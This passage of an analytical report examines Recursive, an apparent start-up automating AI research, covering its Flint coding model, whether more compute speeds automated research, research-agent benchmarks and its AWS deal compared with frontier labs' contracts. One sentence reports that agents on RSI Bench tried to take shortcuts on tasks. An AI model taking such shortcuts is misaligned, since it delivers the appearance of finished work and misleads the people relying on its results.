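But this only lets people check that the programs work. They can't tell from a finished program how many experiments the system ran, how many failed, what they cost, or how often staff stepped in. This matters more for Recursive than for a company that sells software, because Recursive's investors are paying for a process that is supposed to need few people, and almost all the evidence for how well that process works comes from Recursive. Huxiu would have been right to make this narrower complaint.

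### Automated research and self-improvement

Huxiu says no company has made the full loop work, which agrees with what Socher said in July. He called the NanoChat result "an important milestone, but it's not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

Socher's distinction depends on whether the system improves itself or something else. In June it improved a small language model, a training program and a set of kernels, but the agents that made these improvements were no better at research afterwards. In true recursive self-improvement, as Socher defines it, an AI recognizes its own shortcomings, has access to everything that produced it, including its initial training, later reinforcement learning and harness, and updates all of this in its next version.

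By that definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine, though small, was in one way closer to the goal than Recursive's newer system was in June, because it rewrote the code of the agents that did the rewriting. But it never changed the underlying language model, whose existing abilities limited how much the system could improve.

Four weeks after the talk, Amazon's press release quoted Socher as saying that the system's advantage "will compound" as the research loops run on their own. An advantage compounds when each gain makes the next one easier. Some of the June work could have that effect on a small scale. If Recursive ran its own agents on better kernels, it would get more research from the same GPUs, and it could use some of that research to improve the kernels further. But kernels have a speed limit, and the system's SOL-ExecBench score of 0.754 already put it more than halfway from the PyTorch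 baseline to that limit. For the advantage to keep compounding, the agents would have to get better at research, and the June results include no example of this.

### Flint

Recursive released its first model on 21 October 2026. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes it as a coding model that runs on a laptop, so programmers can work offline and keep their code private. The licence lets anyone use and change the model for free.

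Flint has about 40 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only about 2.5 billion of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. According to 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, Flint contains 256 small networks, or "experts". For each token it uses six of them, plus one more that is always active. A laptop has to store the whole model but uses only a small part of it to process each token, which makes Flint fast.

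Recursive says that its staff and agents needed less than four months to build Flint, without starting from an existing model, and that the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part of the work. It gives the most detail on three jobs:

- For the design, the system started from a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried different numbers and sizes of experts. Recursive chose the version with the best predicted mix of speed and coding ability.
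- For compression, the system looked for ways to store each parameter in about 4 bits, down from 16. It applied this even to the final layer, which developers usually leave alone. To recover the lost accuracy, the compressed model then trained on answers it had generated in advance, with the 16-bit original as its teacher. The compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the original.
- For speed, the system wrote kernels for Apple's and Nvidia's chips.

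The compression makes Flint practical. At 16 bits per parameter, its 40 billion parameters would take up 80 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Socher said the low-bit work shrank Flint by 71% (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*), which would leave it at about 23 gigabytes.

The system's share of the work on Flint is less clear. Constantin's headline uses the word "largely", while Recursive says that the system "helped", which could mean anything from running the whole project to tuning what engineers had designed. Recursive lists what the system found but not how much work people did. Nobody has compared Flint with a similar model built by a similar team without the system. Still, Flint is a better test than the June benchmarks, because building a useful model involves many decisions that affect each other, and the result has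 to work for people who did not design the test.

Recursive claims that Flint leads all mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on tests of agentic coding, in which a model works on a task over many steps, but at least one rival has reported higher scores. In August, Ornith (2026) announced a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Ornith reported a score of 79.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, compared with 74.2% for Flint. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands, Ornith reported 68.5%, compared with 54.9% for Flint.

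Each company tested its own model, and such scores depend on the tools and time a model gets. Recursive allowed up to five hours per task and counted a Terminal-Bench task as failed if Flint had looked up the solution online. Stricter rules might explain a gap of 5 points but are less likely to explain one of almost 14, so Recursive's claim to first place looks doubtful.

The highest score in the press also needs care. 杨 gives 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2. That is well above Flint's result on SWE-Bench Verified, although the original SWE-Bench Pro was designed to be the harder test. The second version may be easier, or the article may have misread a chart. (It also credits Tian with creating YOLO, a well-known image-recognition program that other researchers wrote.)

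Speed is Flint's stronger point. Recursive reports more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip, and says that Flint is up to twice as fast as comparable models. According to Constantin, Nvidia wrote that the new code made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark computers without any change to the model. This is the clearest sign that the system's skill on SOL-ExecBench carries over to a real product, though Nvidia's stake in Recursive is again a reason for caution. Otherwise, the early press reports repeated Recursive's own scores, but other people can test the model because it is free to download.

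Recursive wants a research process that gets better with each model it produces, and calls Flint the starting point, but Flint does not make the system self-improving. For that to happen, Flint or a later model would have to take over work inside the Eureka Machine and do it better than the models already there. Flint seems too weak for this. Recursive advises users to split complex tasks into smaller ones, and admits that Flint may need more guidance than the large commercial models.

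Recursive may have used computing from the AWS deal to build Flint, but it does not name a cloud provider in its account of the work. If the work took just under four months, it began in late June or early July. Recursive announced the deal on 28 July, so it could have done most of the training on AWS.

By a rough calculation, Flint could not have used much of the contract. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data, and developers often train small models on 10 to 30 trillion tokens. If Recursive did the same, training Flint took between 1.5 × 10^23 and 4.5 × 10^23 operations. On H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, that is 100,000 to 310,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000 to $900,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Earlier experiments and later training on coding tasks would add to the cost, but even if they made it ten times as large, it would be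 at most about 2% of $410 million.

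## Does more computing make automated research faster?

Recursive is putting into chips money that a conventional lab would put partly into salaries. The argument for this has appeared only in fragments, mostly in quotations from Socher and AWS. Put together, it runs:

- AI agents can do the work of researchers.
- Each experiment suggests further experiments, so the agents will not run out of things to try.
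- Agents and experiments both run on rented chips, so a company can add more of either without hiring anyone.
- The pace of research therefore depends on how much compute a company has, and very little on how many people it employs.

Socher briefly makes the case that more computing speeds up automated research in his "agent count" remark in The Next Web. Jason Bennett, pitching AWS in Amazon's press release, adds that each loop generates the next experiment and that renting many machines turns "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery".

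Bennett's two claims partly conflict. If a loop generates the next experiment, that experiment can't start until the loop finishes, and renting more machines does not shorten the wait. Both claims can be true only if each result leads to many experiments that can run at the same time.

### The limit on parallel work

By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a job can run at most 1/*s* times faster if a share *s* of it must be done in sequence, however many machines work on the rest. If Bennett's "months" are three months and his "days" are three days, he is promising a 30-fold speed-up, so *s* has to be below 1/30, or about 3%.

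The table shows what it would take to finish a job in three days if one machine would need 90.

| Share that has to happen in order | Time for that share alone | Machines needed to finish in three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 30 |
| 1% | 0.9 days | about 42 |
| 2% | 1.8 days | about 74 |
| 3% | 2.7 days | about 290 |
| 5% | 4.5 days | impossible |
| 20% | 18 days | impossible |

When the work divides perfectly, renting lets a company finish sooner at no extra cost, because 30 machines for three days cost the same as one machine for 90 days.

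Some of Recursive's work comes close to this. One GPU can run 25,920 five-minute NanoChat experiments in 90 days. Thirty GPUs can run the same number in three days, in 864 rounds of 30, and each round can build on the one before. The agents would need to quickly think of 30 worthwhile experiments per round. The 235 GPU programs in SOL-ExecBench divide even more easily, since agents can work on each one separately. Trying many settings of the same program, or repeating an experiment to rule out luck, also needs almost no waiting.

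Training a large model is harder to speed up, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, and adding GPUs makes a step faster only up to a point. If testing an idea takes a week, a team can run about 13 tests in a row in three months but can't finish one in three days. So Bennett's claim is plausible for kernels and tiny models, but not for research that depends on long training runs.

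Parallel agents can also waste effort by finding the same thing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, represents this duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. The pace of progress rises with research effort to the power λ, so if λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. With λ at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 30 times the effort would make research 5.5 times as fast, and three months of work would take 16 days. Recursive's threads share what they learn, which should reduce duplication, but the company has not published how much its results improve as it adds agents.

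### What agents do with more GPU time

Prime Intellect's speedrun study, published in August 2026, recorded agents' progress over several days and covered 153 runs with 18 models. The agents had to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The speedrun that Recursive entered measures time in seconds instead. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training program eight times and beat a slightly stricter loss target on average, which made it very unlikely that an agent would pass by luck.

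These are the results for four of the models, with the share of the gap to the human record that each one closed:

| Model | Steps after one day | Steps at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 (41%) | 2,726 (82%) | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 (36%) | 2,920 (54%) | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 (24%) | 2,930 (52%) | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 (19%) | 3,042 (36%) | 6.1 days |

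More time helped all of these models, but with diminishing returns. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, so a later GPU-hour removed about an eighth as many steps as one on the first day.

The choice of model mattered more than the amount of computing. Fable 5 did better in one day, on 192 GPU-hours, than GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.1 days, on about 1,170. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models also led when it compared them after equal numbers of experiments. The stronger models reran experiments with borderline results before giving up on an idea, and retried failed ideas when the rest of the program had changed. The makers of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have both released better models since.

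Running many copies of an agent would have gained much less than letting one continue. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day. If the results follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of three runs would beat the average by about 40 steps, and the best of 30 by about 100. Fable 5 gained almost three times that by building on its own work for another week, using about a quarter of the GPU time that 30 one-day runs would take. The comparison is a little unfair to Recursive, because its agents do not work in isolation, but it suggests that the value of parallel work depends on how well the system combines the results.

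An eight-day run on eight GPUs takes 1,536 GPU-hours. Fable 5's slightly longer run took about 1,670. If the AWS contract buys the 137 million GPU-hours estimated earlier, it could pay for about 89,000 eight-day runs, or 580 times as many as in the whole study. Running the agents themselves also takes computing, which would reduce that number. Prime Intellect mentions a similar test with a cap of $10,000 per run, GPUs included. At that price, $410 million would pay for 41,000 runs.

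Neither figure estimates how many discoveries Recursive can expect. Almost all the models in the study found the same winning ideas, and none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Another 89,000 runs from the same starting point would mostly find those ideas again. The extra runs would be much more useful if each tackled a different problem or started from the best result so far.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that covers a wider range of research. About 60 AI researchers wrote its 45 tasks for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. (Yuandong Tian, one of Recursive's co-founders, is among the senior advisers.) The tasks include choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster. An agent gets a working program and up to 12 H100 GPU-hours to improve it. Its score is the share of the theoretically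 possible improvement that it achieves.

Scale tested 13 models, with three attempts per task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

The pre-training figure looks worse than it is because the theoretical best it is measured against can be out of reach. An example is a loss of zero, which would mean predicting every word of unseen text with certainty. Recursive's NanoChat record would have closed only 2.8% of the gap between the previous best and a loss of zero. Low scores on these tasks can therefore include improvements that are useful to a lab.

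The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and tried to take shortcuts. More computing doesn't help an agent that stops before its time is up. With the same GPU allowance, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points more than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the two models within about a month of each other. For now, a company doing this kind of research might gain more from switching to a better model than from renting more chips.

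### Agents in a working lab

OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for real research tasks, which are messier than benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to both the post and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

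That failure rate is surprising given how well Recursive's system does on kernels, which are part of inference code. One likely reason is that SOL-ExecBench scores every attempt automatically, while a programmer at a lab also has to make new code work with a large existing system.

Extra compute is more useful when a program can score the results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time and each attempt is independent. If a program can recognize a correct answer, three attempts raise the chance of success to 84%. If correct answers can't be identified, errors carry over from one task to the next, and a project that depends on five such tasks in a row would succeed about 2% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task once will often do so again, but the contrast explains why Recursive began with benchmarks that a computer can score.

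People still do much of the checking at OpenAI. An earlier post in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to September needed at least one human intervention. Staff also chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the lab's compute had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

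The September post contains better evidence that researchers do not run out of experiments. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to them fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed GPUs for other models. A lab that can refill its GPUs that quickly has plenty of ideas waiting, although the ones it had given lower priority are presumably less promising. OpenAI called compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

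The spending figures also make Recursive's deal look less unusual. The $410 million, spread over three years and 25 employees, comes to about $15,000 per person per day for agents and experiments together. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 by the November post, at the prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day for agents alone.

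### Can research labour replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI research. Their question was whether AI could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. In their model, research effort *F* depends on compute for experiments, *K*, and on labour from people or agents, *L*:

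*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a lab gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 2, effort rises about 30-fold, because the extra labour can go into planning better experiments and choosing among them. If σ is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

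Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs used much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, labs can substitute compute for employees, and the estimated σ is 2.58.

But a lab may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, and those models grew so fast that each test became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such tests instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

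The data are too weak to decide between the two. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what labs used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts large tests, this implies that the number of tests never changed, and they say the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

Prime Intellect's records contain small examples of both cases. In 42 runs, agents found that a program's score varied much less when they repeated it with the same random numbers than with new ones. Testing two programs on the same random numbers let them detect smaller improvements with the same GPU time, so thought replaced compute. In the other case, Kimi K3 used a simulation to tune one part of the training method until it was almost mathematically perfect, but only the real training run showed that the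 result was slightly worse than before.

The AWS deal makes more sense under the bottleneck theory, which people usually cite against rapid self-improvement. If labour can't replace compute, a company with plenty of agents needs chips above all, though its supply of chips will also limit its progress. If labour can replace compute, better agents or a few more good researchers could save Recursive much of the $410 million.

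*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running agents and for training as separate bottlenecks, alongside labour and data. Recursive has to pay for all three kinds of compute from one budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which cites Whitfill and Wu, leaves out experiments and training and examines when AI labour can replace human labour. It assumes that research tasks depend on each other, so the tasks only people can do limit progress on the rest. On that assumption, a staff of 25 could become the bottleneck even with unlimited chips.

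METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

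In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, uses it to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and that σ is 1, between the two estimates above. Research effort is then the square root of the product of compute and labour, so a lab needs four times the labour to double its research effort on the same compute. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find and other factors, Cotra estimates that AI boosts labour roughly tenfold, close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic staff report informally.

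The same formula gives a rough idea of what Recursive gets for its money. If it doubled only its compute for experiments, research would go 41% faster. If it also doubled its agents, research would go twice as fast, not counting any loss from duplicated work.

Cotra adds that a tenfold boost is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than giving each one a team of ten. Anthropic probably could not have matched it by hiring any number of people. More GPUs mostly add agents, which is like adding the team of ten. They can also make each agent somewhat faster, but a better model does more to improve how well each agent works.

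Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what the lab's models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to both Kaplan and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion of Kaplan's post, a commenter pointed out that this wording doesn't rule out the largest models having used more.

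Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if labs use large amounts of compute to find algorithms that reduce the compute needed to train each model. The AWS contract probably buys between 1 and 2 × 10^26 operations in total, so a single model at Kaplan's limit would use between half and all of it. Many Claude models used considerably less, and Recursive would have enough compute to train one of that size. But it lacks the algorithms, and the experiments to find them would take additional compute.

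Some proposals for slowing AI down also depend on compute being hard to replace. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting labs to using 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay would be shorter if labs could make up for the lost compute with better agents.

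### Do gains on small models carry over?

A five-minute NanoChat run takes about 1.2 × 10^17 operations, if the GPU reaches 40% of its peak speed. Training Flint probably took more than a million times as many. An improvement that Recursive finds on NanoChat is useful in a product only if it still works at that larger scale.

Many ideas for making training more efficient change in value with the amount of computing used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, the design that Flint uses. The design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient at 10^25. A system that tested ideas only on small models could mistake such an idea for a minor one, or discard it if it made the small model worse.

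Davidson asks whether this undermines forecasts of very rapid self-improvement, which rely on past gains in efficiency. Some of those gains came from ideas that became more useful only because labs kept building larger models. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because labs probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. A small distortion would matter little for the forecasts, but it wouldn't help Recursive find the ideas that work only at a scale it can rarely afford.

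Labs deal with the problem by testing ideas at several sizes and extrapolating. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a lab that can trust results from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model. If the largest model took 10^26 operations to train, each experiment would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, or $208,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The whole contract could pay for 1.6 billion NanoChat runs but only about 2,000 experiments of this size, fewer than two a day over three years. The agents would therefore have to choose carefully which ideas to test, and Yi and Gosai found that poor choices were one of the main faults.

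## How does the deal compare with other AI companies' computing deals?

Recursive's $410 million contract is very small compared with those OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. In November 2025, OpenAI committed $38 billion to AWS over seven years (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI expanded that agreement by $100 billion over eight years.

Anthropic's contracts are public in unusual detail because the company had to describe them to investors before selling shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) reports a six-year contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company.

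The last column of the table compares each contract with a funding round the buyer closed in 2026. The rounds were $650 million for Recursive, $122 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from youraireference.pages.dev (2026), a weaker source than the others, though in February GeekWire had already reported OpenAI's round at $110 billion.

| Contract | Total | Length | Average per year | Share of funding round |
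|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive with AWS | $0.41 billion | undisclosed | $0.08–0.21 billion, if two to five years | 63% |
| OpenAI with AWS, 2025 | $38 billion | 7 years | $5.4 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI with AWS, 2026 expansion | $100 billion | 8 years | $12.5 billion | 82% |
| Anthropic with Amazon | at least $110 billion | 10 years | $11.0 billion | 169% |
| Anthropic with Google | at least $121.3 billion | 7.3 years | $16.5 billion | 187% |
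| Anthropic with Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 6.7 years | $6.7 billion | 69% |
| Anthropic with Lambda | $35 billion | 6 years | $5.8 billion | 54% |

If OpenAI spends evenly over its two AWS contracts, it will spend $410 million in less than nine days. Google has its own data centres but also rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Recursive's whole contract would cover about two weeks of that rent.

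The SpaceX price works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour, not far below the $12.36 that AWS charged in July to reserve a B200. If the chips are of a similar generation to the B200, even Google got only a modest discount in mid-2026, so Recursive probably did not get a very large one.

### How much Anthropic has committed

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because the totals count different things. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's October filing described more than $750 billion of computing deals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) breaks this down into at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, with chip leases making up the rest. Parekh, who covered a draft of the filing, reported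 that up to $150 billion of the total was still under negotiation.

Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that is estimated rent on leases that had not started by the end of September. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) leaves out data-centre leases to avoid double counting, since a tenant may resell the same capacity as cloud computing. It counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has signed for $70.9 billion.

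Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, which is easier to compare with Recursive's deal than a total that runs for almost 20 years. Recursive's entire $410 million contract equals about two days of those payments.

### Is Recursive "buying compute like a frontier lab"?

Recursive's deal is much closer in size to that of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, than to those of frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models. The Next Web was therefore wrong about the amount when it described Recursive as "buying compute like a frontier lab". Cohere signed a five-year, $525.6 million contract with the cloud company Boost Run, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*, and will pay an average of about $105 million a year. Recursive will pay more than that each year if its contract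 lasts three years and less if it lasts five.

Compute is probably the largest expense for both Recursive and Anthropic. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Sean's calculation, and Recursive has committed a sum equal to 63% of its May funding round. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic pays for compute out of revenue every quarter, while Recursive will spend a one-time sum of investors' money over several years.

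Relative to funding alone, Recursive's deal is more cautious than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic's commitments are about 14 times its $65 billion round, and OpenAI's signed contracts are six times its $122 billion round. Those companies can commit far more than they have raised because they expect customers to pay most of the bill, whereas Recursive had no product to sell when it signed.

The Next Web also wrote that Recursive was buying "on the terms of a frontier lab", which nobody outside the deal can check. Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum in its Google or Amazon contracts, and it can leave the Amazon contract early only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Its Microsoft contract also lets it cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That right would be valuable to Recursive when chips are scarce, but small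 customers have less power to demand it. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, so even frontier labs' contracts do not set one clear standard.

Thinking Machines Lab, a young company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, plans to use much more computing than Recursive. In March 2026, it announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with the first due in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). The announcement did not give a price for the computing.

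Renting a gigawatt would cost $20 billion a year at Cape Fear Advisors' rate of $20 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, Recursive's $410 million, spread over three years, would rent about 1/150 of a gigawatt.

*Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines was in talks in September to raise $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. That would cover three or four months' rent on a full gigawatt of computing capacity. The company may own its machines or install them gradually, so its actual costs could be quite different, but it would still need much more money than it was trying to raise. Recursive's $410 million deal looks restrained by comparison.

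### Other start-ups building self-improving AI

Recursive has also raised less than two other companies in its field, self-improving AI. Huxiu counted more than $3 billion of investment in the field in the six months to October 2026, most of which went to Ineffable Intelligence ($1.1 billion), Discovery Loop (about $1 billion) and Recursive ($650 million).

Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The company is based in London, where Recursive has its registered office, and the British government's AI fund is an investor. Ineffable wants its AI to learn mainly through trial and error and to rely less on text written by people.

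*Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June 2026. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. More is public about Ineffable's hardware than about Recursive's, but Recursive has disclosed the price of its deal. If Ineffable committed the same share of its money as Recursive, it would spend about $690 million.

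Discovery Loop's founders include Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and several other senior Google researchers. Soon after raising its first $1 billion, the company sought more at a valuation of $50 billion, more than ten times Recursive's. Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, was valued at $1 billion and within a quarter was in talks at a $5 billion valuation. Huxiu does not report how much computing either company has bought.

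None of these companies had a product when it raised its first large sum, and most had 20 to 30 people, so Recursive's small staff and large budget are normal for this group. Funding is only a loose guide to how many chips the companies will rent, because they hope to achieve self-improvement in different ways and some may need much less computing than others.

Chinese start-ups in the field have raised much smaller sums. A Tsinghua University researcher founded one of the earliest, 超衍智能, in June 2026, and it raised nearly 400 million yuan (about $60 million) in three months. Recursive's AWS contract alone is worth about seven times that.

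### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Amazon has this arrangement with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Recursive's investors and suppliers are connected more loosely:

- Amazon invests in OpenAI → OpenAI rents computers from AWS → the money comes back to Amazon.
- Nvidia and AMD invest in Recursive → Recursive rents computers from AWS → AWS buys chips → some of the money may come back to Nvidia and AMD.
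- Alphabet's venture arm invests in Recursive → Recursive rents computers from AWS → the money goes to a competitor of Google.

*Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid OpenAI the full $50 billion by early August 2026, in return for about 5% of the company. That would pay for 36% of OpenAI's AWS contracts, or nearly three years of them at an even rate. Amazon also agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and possibly $20 billion more, when Anthropic made its latest commitment to AWS, according to *Top 10 AWS News Stories Of 2026 So Far* (Haranas, 2026). Both companies still have to get most of the money for the computing from other sources.

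One worry is that these arrangements make demand look stronger than it is. If Amazon invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on AWS, Amazon reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside money has come in. Amazon also gets shares, but their value depends on the customer eventually earning money from others.

A supplier that also owns shares in its customer can lose twice. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June, according to Bishop, which is more than the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. If Anthropic ran into serious trouble, Amazon could lose both a large customer and much of the value of those shares. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that some suppliers have also lent Anthropic money. Those suppliers could lose on the loans too.

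Chipmakers also invest in AI companies. The Next Web cites AMD's $5 billion investment in Anthropic and Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence, the lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Nvidia also agreed to back the first phase of an Ohio data-centre project with up to $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). OpenAI has arranged to use up to about 8 gigawatts of computing there.

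Recursive's deal is only weakly circular. AWS reportedly owns none of the company, so it is not funding its own sale. Nvidia could get some money back through AWS's chip purchases, but AWS would almost certainly buy the same number of chips without Recursive. AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, and Recursive's contract might occupy about 5,000. If Recursive uses Amazon's Trainium chips, even less of the money will reach Nvidia.

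Alphabet's investment in Recursive is nearly the opposite of a circular deal, because its venture arm takes the risk that Recursive will fail while AWS gets the sales. Like any other investor, Alphabet gains only if Recursive's shares rise in value.

As far as anyone has reported, Recursive raised its money by selling shares, not by borrowing. If it failed, its investors would take most of the loss, and Amazon would lose a contract that is tiny relative to its business.

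Defenders of circular deals argue that revenue will catch up with the commitments. Investors were already worried in November 2025 that OpenAI could not afford the deals it had signed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed these worries as "breathless concern" and called the spending "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing.

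Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a more careful case, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic must arrange computing years before it knows how much customers will want. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen.

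Anthropic's results since then partly support the defenders. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, and a year later it spent 55% of it, according to Zinner. But in the third quarter of 2026 those costs grew by 77% while revenue grew by 47%. Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June, according to Kahn, compared with the $475 billion or more that Anthropic had promised cloud companies. If demand fell, customers could leave quickly and Anthropic would still have to pay.

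Recursive cannot yet defend the deal by pointing to revenue, because it released Flint for free. Amodei's point about losing customers does not apply either, since Recursive had none when it signed. To justify committing early, it needs to argue that running more experiments now will make its later research better or cheaper.

### What AWS gains

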